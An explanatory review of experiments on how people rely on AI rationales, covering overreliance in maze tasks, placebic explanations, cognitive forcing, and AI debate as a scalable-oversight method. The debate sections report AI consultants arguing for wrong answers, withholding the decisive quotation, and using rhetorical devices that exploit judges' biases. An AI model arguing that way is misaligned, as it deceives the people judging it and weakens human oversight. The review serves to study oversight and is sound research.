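The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in the explanations for only three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable anyway. Comparing agreement on the same three questions with and without the contradictory sentences would show whether the contradictions themselves reduced agreement.

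A visible contradiction is evidently easy to overlook. About 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. Friedman and colleagues changed GPT-5's conclusion but left its reasoning intact, so that the conclusion no longer followed. People missed at least about half of these errors, depending on length. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, however, ChatGPT's self-contradictions did help some of the fact-checkers.

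Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. This would help with explanations like the one about Brazil, but it would miss consistent explanations built on false facts, just as training in logic would. Readers might also assume that an answer without highlights was safe to trust.

### Reasons with nothing in them

If people respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content, an empty one should work almost as well as a good one. The classic evidence for this comes from a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a copier in a university library and ask to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.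 The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Popular accounts often leave out the second result and conclude that any reason will work.

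Even the first result is uncertain, because each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The increase from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. A statistical critique, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates a standard error of 14 points for this 33-point difference, so the difference is only just statistically significant. The data are too noisy to establish that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones.

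A later attempt to repeat the experiment failed. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes found that people at copiers paid attention to the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said they felt sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is plausible but much weaker than the conclusion usually drawn from the original experiment.

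*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, tested empty explanations from an AI nutrition recommender on 30 people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones in this experiment. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the two.

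Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger test that also measured performance. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. One group saw nothing more, a second saw explanations that added no information, and a third saw explanations of why that age was best. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

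People rated the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. But those who had seen useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the new cases than those who had seen empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations had no detectable benefit over no explanation. The experiment tested what people learned from the explanations, but not whether people follow a recommendation they are looking at.

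Evidence on the effect of empty explanations is mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI. They also cite work by Liu in which such explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The bogus explanations were plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Unlike Langer's empty explanation, "because I have to make copies", they gave people something to disagree with.

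A more recent paper is easy to mistake for evidence about people. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that the mere presence of text raised confidence. Their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for human readers. The models judged how far off forecasts of a household's electricity use were. They saw no rationale, the rationale for that forecast or the rationale for a different week's forecast:

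| Rationale | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The matching rationale significantly raised the models' confidence. The mismatched one's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the two effects did not differ significantly. So even for language models, the results only weakly support the claim that any text raises confidence. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect may be larger in people, but they did not test people.

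### Losing the option of "I don't know"

In most of the experiments so far, people had to give an answer. In practice, it is often best to leave the question open when a recommendation is doubtful. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. They told the AI to answer briefly and never compared answers with and without reasons, so the experiments concern advice, not rationales as such.

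The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, people decided whether to see its advice. In the last, the advice appeared automatically. In three experiments, some people also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined:

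| Experiment | No AI | AI advice | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Across experiments 2 to 4, the share of questions that people answered correctly without money at stake fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with advice. The advice therefore replaced answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

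Putting money at stake restored a little of the caution that people lost when they had AI advice. In experiments 3 and 4, it raised their share of "I don't know" answers by about 6 percentage points, though it had no clear effect in experiment 2. People who could choose whether to see the advice also asked for it less often when money was at stake. By a rough calculation, people in experiment 3 with money at stake still lost about 36 cents over the six questions when they had AI advice, compared with about 3 cents when they didn't.

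Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Several leading models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the advice. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice they have no particular reason to suspect, but not that people would be wrong to stop answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

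They also don't show whether explanations would strengthen or weaken the effect. A fluent explanation might remove any remaining doubt, while one that expressed uncertainty might make "I don't know" seem acceptable again. An experiment could test this by showing people the same answers with and without explanations and letting them decline to answer.

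## Mazes: rationales that are cheaper to check than the task

Checking a route through a maze takes much less effort than finding one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this difference to show that explanations can stop people from following an AI's mistakes. This is the best-known result in favour of explanations, but the explanation that worked was a line drawn on the maze, and a version in words had no detectable effect.

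### The maze experiments

In each maze, people had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. An easy maze had 10 squares on each side, a medium one 25 and a hard one 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that unaided people scored in pilot tests.

Some people saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers did this so that poor explanations wouldn't confuse the results, but it means every mistake came with visible proof, which few real rationales offer.

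People first did practice mazes and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did either 30 easy and medium mazes, six of which came with wrong recommendations, or 15 hard mazes, three of which did. The five experiments had 731 participants in total, who were paid a basic $4 for about 20 minutes.

The first experiment compared 170 people who saw the recommendation alone with 170 who also saw the line. The paper shows the rates of overreliance in charts and gives the differences as model coefficients, which make sense only as log-odds. The table converts them to ordinary odds, meaning the chance of following a wrong recommendation divided by the chance of not following it. The last row comes from a later experiment that paid bonuses:

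| Mazes | How many times higher the odds were without the line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Hard, with bonuses | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |

Going by the odds ratio of 5.7 in the table, someone who would follow 70% of wrong recommendations on hard mazes without the line would follow about 29% with it. The line also raised overall accuracy on these mazes, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

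Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that explanations had no effect on easy mazes. The interval is too wide to support that, because it includes an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. Even without the line, people rarely followed wrong recommendations on easy mazes, so it had few mistakes to prevent. The experiment shows the line helped on hard mazes, but not that it helped more there than on easy ones.

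A second experiment added 170 people who saw the written directions. On medium and hard mazes, they followed wrong recommendations more often than people who saw the line, and did no better than people who saw the recommendation alone. The directions described the same route as the line, but a reader had to trace them through the maze one square at a time.

The researchers then tried to make the mistakes even more obvious. For 16 people, the line stopped when it reached a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue after crossing one. Nobody in the blue-line group followed a wrong recommendation, but this covers only about 45 decisions, so the true rate of following wrong recommendations could still be as high as 6%. The blue line also worked more like an alarm than an explanation, since it appeared only when the AI was wrong. A system that can detect its own mistake could look for another route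 instead of showing the wrong one.

Before the mazes, the researchers had asked people questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in it. The easy version used one paragraph and the hard version used five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they had skimmed the text for the answer, so even the hard version may have been too easy. The successful result therefore comes from a task the researchers chose because they could make checking much easier than solving.

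### Solving, checking or accepting

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results with a cost-benefit model. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's explanation or accept the recommendation, and tends to choose whichever gives the most benefit for the effort. The researchers don't assume people weigh these options consciously.

An example with invented numbers shows how an easier check can change the choice. Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and solving a hard maze takes effort that the person values at 20 cents. Checking the written directions takes effort worth 12 cents, while checking the line takes effort worth 2. Suppose also that the person never makes mistakes when solving or checking. A person who finds a mistake in the AI's answer must still solve the maze, which adds an average of 4 cents (20% of 20) to the effort of checking.

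| Choice | Expected reward | Expected effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Solve the maze | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Check the written directions | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| Check the line | 50 | 6 | 44 |

When the AI's recommendation comes alone or with written directions, the person's best choice is to accept it, which means following every mistake. Adding the line makes checking the best choice, and the person then catches every mistake.

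More generally, let p be the AI's accuracy, B the reward for a right answer, s the effort of solving and c the effort of checking. Accepting is worth pB, and checking is worth B − c − (1 − p)s. Checking is therefore better than accepting when

c < (1 − p)(B − s)

In the example, the limit is 0.2 × 30 = 6 cents. If the reward doubles to 100 cents, the limit rises to 16 cents, and even the written directions become worth checking. On an easy maze that takes 3 cents of effort to solve, solving is worth 47 cents and checking the line is worth 47.4 cents. People would catch the mistakes with or without the line, so it would make little difference.

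Two of the experiments tested the model more directly. In one, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. With the larger bonus, the odds of following a wrong recommendation were about 2.5 times lower.

In the other, 76 people repeatedly chose between doing a maze with the recommendation alone for 100 credits and with an explanation for fewer credits. The credits offered with the explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they didn't, until the offer settled near the point where they valued both options equally. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for the written directions. They gave up about 17 more for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones.

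The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people weigh effort against reward, because only the reward changed. The difference between the line and the written directions may have a simpler explanation, since a line through a wall is easier to notice even for someone who isn't weighing effort against reward.

Under this model, people also have less reason to check an AI as it becomes more accurate. If the AI in the example were right 99% of the time, checking would be worthwhile only when it took less than 0.3 cents' worth of effort, so the person would stop checking even the line. That may be sensible for someone who loses 50 cents by being wrong, but it is more worrying when the mistake harms a patient or an applicant.

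Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that following an AI's wrong advice is not always inappropriate reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, even if it later turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew at the time. The usual measure of overreliance still counts the harm from these mistakes, but it doesn't show that the person chose badly.

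### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. By "better" they mean that the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a suitable colouring can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each connection. Similarly, a route through a maze can be hard to find, but a line drawn through it is easy to check.

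If people could verify every answer perfectly, they would accept all of the AI's right answers and solve the other cases themselves. With h as the person's accuracy alone, their combined accuracy would be

p + (1 − p)h

For the mazes, that gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835, or about 97%, well above what the person or the AI would score alone. Even a poor AI would help a little. In a hypothetical example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time would score 82% with advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time.

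Small changes to a task can make the same explanation useless for verification. Suppose people have to find the nearest of three exits. A line to the recommended exit shows that they can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. They also predict that a line covering 90% of a route would still help, because it would leave little to check. They did not test either prediction.

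As evidence, they list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, so did people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores without explanations.

The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an explanation allows verification. They decided that the written arguments for LSAT questions didn't, yet other rationales for such questions later produced a large benefit. A better test would first measure how long people take to check an explanation and how often they get it right, then use these measurements to predict whether the explanation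 improves decisions.

The argument fits much of the other evidence. The rationales for income and student forecasts gave people no way to verify the prediction and did not detectably improve accuracy. In fact-checking, people were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones when they had source passages than when they had a rationale.

A rationale can also help without letting people verify the answer. Most simply, it can persuade them to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, as probably happened with used cars. Fok and Weld accept that rationales can help this way, but this doesn't meet their standard.

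A rationale may also mention something the person had overlooked. Suppose an AI recommends postponing roadworks because the school next door has exams that week. The planner can check the exam dates but not whether postponing is best. She might keep the schedule and move the noisy work to the evenings. The rationale would have improved her decision even though she couldn't verify the recommendation and didn't follow it. Similarly, language models have pointed researchers to details they had missed in the abstracts of papers.

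But new information doesn't always help people judge. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) found that explanations with background information made people more confident in both their right and wrong judgements.

An explanation can also reveal that the AI was looking at the wrong thing. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor would have good reason to distrust the diagnosis without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, and the doctor might then reject it.

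*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the mazes. Explanations based on the features of a case reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which seems to be the reverse of the maze result. This is probably because tasks can be hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of searching to solve, but anyone can see whether a proposed path crosses a wall. When a decision is hard because the person lacks knowledge, they may also lack the knowledge to judge the explanation. Making a task harder therefore favours explanations only if they stay easy to check.

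### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, instead of making checks easier. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Medicine used them before AI designers did, in the form of checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated change in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.

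Some people saw the recommendation and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first. The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
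| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the explanation shown at once and 67% with forcing. Putting both changes into the accuracy formula gives

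change in accuracy = 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 point

People got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The difference in how often they followed each rose from about 8 percentage points (72 − 64) to 19 (67 − 48).

Everyone who had the AI's help could see an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of adding forcing to an explanation. It can't show whether an explanation improves on a recommendation alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works because it makes relying on the AI take more time or effort. This seems most plausible when people have to answer first. By then they have already worked out an answer, so accepting the AI's saves them no effort. A 30-second wait takes the same time whatever they decide, and helps only if they use it to think.

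### What forcing costs, and whom it helps

Later accounts emphasise that people dislike forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that participants disliked it, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that people often found the most effective versions frustrating. The average ratings in the 2021 experiment were milder, on a scale from 1 to 5:

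| | Explanation at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a version more did worse when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence for a trade-off. But people who never noticed the mistakes would have had less reason to lose trust, so the ratings could be a result of overreliance as much as a cause of it.

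A participant in a 15-minute experiment also can't switch to another product. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such obstacles more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

A milder approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none, so the experiments isolate the effect of the explanation.

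Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The cost-benefit model would predict this, since partial explanations take more work to check. The result also roughly fits Fok and Weld's guess that showing most of a route would be enough to help. But it is evidence against withholding information just to make people think, at least where the full explanation is easy to check.

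Measures that require mental effort may mainly help people who enjoy it. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with questions such as whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones. In the 2025 experiments, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing helped such people more, but their evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, forcing raised correct choices from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. The difference was clearer when people also had to pick the best replacement, with correct choices rising from 2% to 11% and from 3% to 6%, respectively.

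Easy checks may help more for people with a lower need for cognition, whom cognitive forcing helps least. On medium mazes, the line reduced overreliance more for these people, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers found no such pattern on hard mazes.

Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Thinking longer may not help much when nothing in the case would reveal the mistake. Doctors may also lack the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they were too busy to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

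Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out another limitation of forcing. Forcing makes people consider other options, but the explanation they see covers only the AI's choice. Someone who doubts the recommendation has to work out the case for any other answer without help.

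## One AI arguing or two: rationales for both sides

Researchers have tried having two AIs argue for opposing answers, so that people don't have to work out the case against an AI's answer alone. In most of these experiments, people decided better after reading both sides than after reading one. But the single AI was wrong half the time, and the advantage of reading both sides could disappear if it were usually right.

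### Consultancy and debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

To test debate, researchers need advisers who know something the judge doesn't. The best-known experiments use questions about a short story that only the advisers can read. The judge sees the question and two possible answers. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers pick at random. Advisers can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match it word for word.

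Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, is a severe test of a one-sided rationale because a judge who always followed the consultant would be right only half the time. Consultants can write as much as two debaters combined, so the amount of text doesn't explain any difference between consultancy and debate. No group sees an answer without reasons, so the experiments measure what the opposing side adds, not what a rationale adds to a recommendation.

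### One question in both formats

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the study's transcripts. One question was why nobody in a town knows who Haron Gorka is. The right answer was that he is a visitor from another star, and the wrong one was that he is using a fake name.

In the consultancy, the AI argued that the name Haron Gorka was fake. It quoted a post office worker who didn't know anyone by that name, and added that the police didn't either. The judge asked two sensible questions, whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor and whether there was any evidence that the name was false. Both times the AI cited the townspeople who had never heard of him, and the judge decided the name was fake.

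The AI's quotations were real, but they fit both answers. The line that could separate the answers was elsewhere in the story: "We've been tripping for centuries, visiting every habitable star system". Quoting it wouldn't help a consultant argue for the fake name, and the judge couldn't search for it. In a debate, the opposing AI could quote it, and the judge could then check each answer against both passages. Only the interstellar visitor answer explains the line about star systems.

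An opponent can also use a quotation to contradict a specific claim. In one debate, an AI claimed that a boy had taught his friend Teena about isotopes during a hike. Its opponent quoted Teena's mother asking the boy to explain isotopes, and pointed out that this conversation took place at dinner, after the hike. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

But verifying a quotation proves only that the words are in the story. In another debate, the two AIs disagreed about which character had spoken a line about tourists. The AI arguing for the right answer kept repeating one quotation instead of choosing a passage that showed who was speaking, and the judge narrowly picked the wrong answer.

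### Judges who couldn't read the story

The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 90 seconds with the text, and reading one argument for each answer didn't make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and found no benefit either.

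Later experiments hid the story completely and allowed longer exchanges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people act as both advisers and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. They also tried GPT-4 as the adviser. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. Their 21 judges answered 47 questions. The table shows how often the judges were right:

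| Advisers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | 78% | 88% |

The advantage of debate was statistically significant with human advisers (p = 0.04) and with GPT-4-Turbo. The 2023 result is less reliable because Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after they began running debates, and the mix of participants changed in that time.

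Debate probably didn't help with GPT-4 because the model was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, as a lone consultant, argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

Debate also improved calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In the 2023 experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points in debates with human advisers and 17 in consultancies. In 2024, judges were also better calibrated in debates, where they tended to be underconfident. In the debates without questions from the judge, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence would have retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

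Khan and colleagues found that judges' mistakes had different causes in the two formats. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the adviser with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Better advisers could reduce the mistakes in debates, but a better consultant might hide the evidence more skilfully.

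One-sided rationales were still useful here. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, so consultancy raised accuracy by about 18 points even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Its quotations probably helped by giving judges facts about a story they couldn't read.

### Contested claims

People usually have some opinion about a question before they ask an AI, and can look things up. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about Covid-19, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person gave an answer, questioned either one GPT-4o adviser or two over three rounds, and answered again. The advisers could cite sources. There were 448 sessions in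 each format:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | | |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| **Debate** | | |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The biggest danger in consultancy was that people would abandon a correct answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them switched.

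Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, as measured by the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

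Debate's advantage was larger among people with mainstream views, which Rahman and colleagues emphasise, but in their test the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics, with no hidden text. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

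The two groups started 10 points apart, which weakens the comparison's support for debate. People who start below 50% on a two-option question can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, so its final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing.

Results from two other groups in the same study make a real benefit more likely. These groups also read debates, before discussing them with other people or with AIs. Their accuracy started close to 50% and rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

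The discussions that followed added almost nothing, but combining verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted several judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98% in a similar way.

### Do judges reward the truth or the better speaker?

A judge who can't check the facts may choose whichever side argues better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this by having 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical devices designed to exploit common biases. These devices moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong.

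This shows that style can sway a debate, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetorical devices had already swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used the devices, where the effects might cancel out.

They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may have little to do with this difference, because the correct side always spoke first in the same two mystery stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder.

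Supporters of debate reply that skill helps the truthful side more, because it has better evidence. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, though neither change was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues also found that people judged debates less accurately when weaker models argued, though on different questions. These results support this argument for stories with verified quotations, but not for subjects where an adviser can invent evidence.

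Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Without verified quotations, they write, an adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different version of the story, and the judge couldn't tell. In their experiment, accuracy was 28 points higher with debate than with no adviser, while debates on Covid-19 claims raised it by 7 points. This difference fits their warning.

Hiding the story from judges also makes debate look more necessary than it often is. People who could read the whole text answered questions of this kind correctly at least 89% of the time, about as often as judges who read only the debate. Debate saves judges from reading a long document, but if the decisive passage is short and one click away, a link to it might work just as well.

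When no single quotation settles a dispute, the advisers could work together to find a point that would settle it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that they narrow their disagreement to something simple enough for the judge to verify, instead of each trying to win.

### False balance

Arguing equally forcefully for both answers can make them seem equally likely. That's reasonable if the AI is right half the time, but it could mislead people if the AI is right nine times in ten.

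The Covid-19 experiment allows a rough estimate of the cost. The published figures imply that people ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If p is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, then

accuracy with consultancy = 84p + 37(1 − p)

People scored 70% with debate. They would score the same with a consultant that was right on 70% of claims, and about 79% with one that was right on 90%. They might do better still with the more accurate consultant if they knew how reliable it was and trusted it more. This comparison assumes that debate works equally well whether the AI is right or wrong about a claim.

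Debate could still be preferable where the AI's errors are especially harmful. Of 100 claims, the consultant would be wrong on 10, and people would accept about 6 of those errors. With debate they would accept about 3, but they would also reject about 27 of the 90 right answers instead of 14. Debate would therefore be worth using if accepting an AI's error did at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

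In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time, and chose questions on law, medicine and an invented language so that the AI was right on three out of four. People answered alone, talked to the AI and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

People who read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments had no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, people who read them did better than the others when the AI was wrong. But they also moved less toward the AI's answer in general, and their Brier scores were significantly worse.

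Arguments for both answers therefore had roughly the opposite effect to most one-sided rationales. The same was true for the fact-checkers who read ChatGPT's rationales for both verdicts.

If the AI's probabilities are accurate, one remedy is to show them alongside the arguments, so that readers know when one side is much more likely to be right.

### When the judge is also an AI

Developers would like AI models to judge debates too, because people are slow and expensive. But results with model judges sometimes differ from results with human judges, so they don't show what people would do.

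Debate has helped model judges most when they can't see the text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo as judge scored 48% with no adviser, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. The judge did even better when the advisers supplied only quotations and no arguments, because the arguments helped the wrong side more. If people reacted the same way, the evidence would help them more than the rationale built around it, but nobody tested the quotation-only version on people.

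When no text is hidden from the judge, results for debate are mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results on a narrower task, in which the judge sees a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether to reward the answer.

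### A short list of reasons for and against

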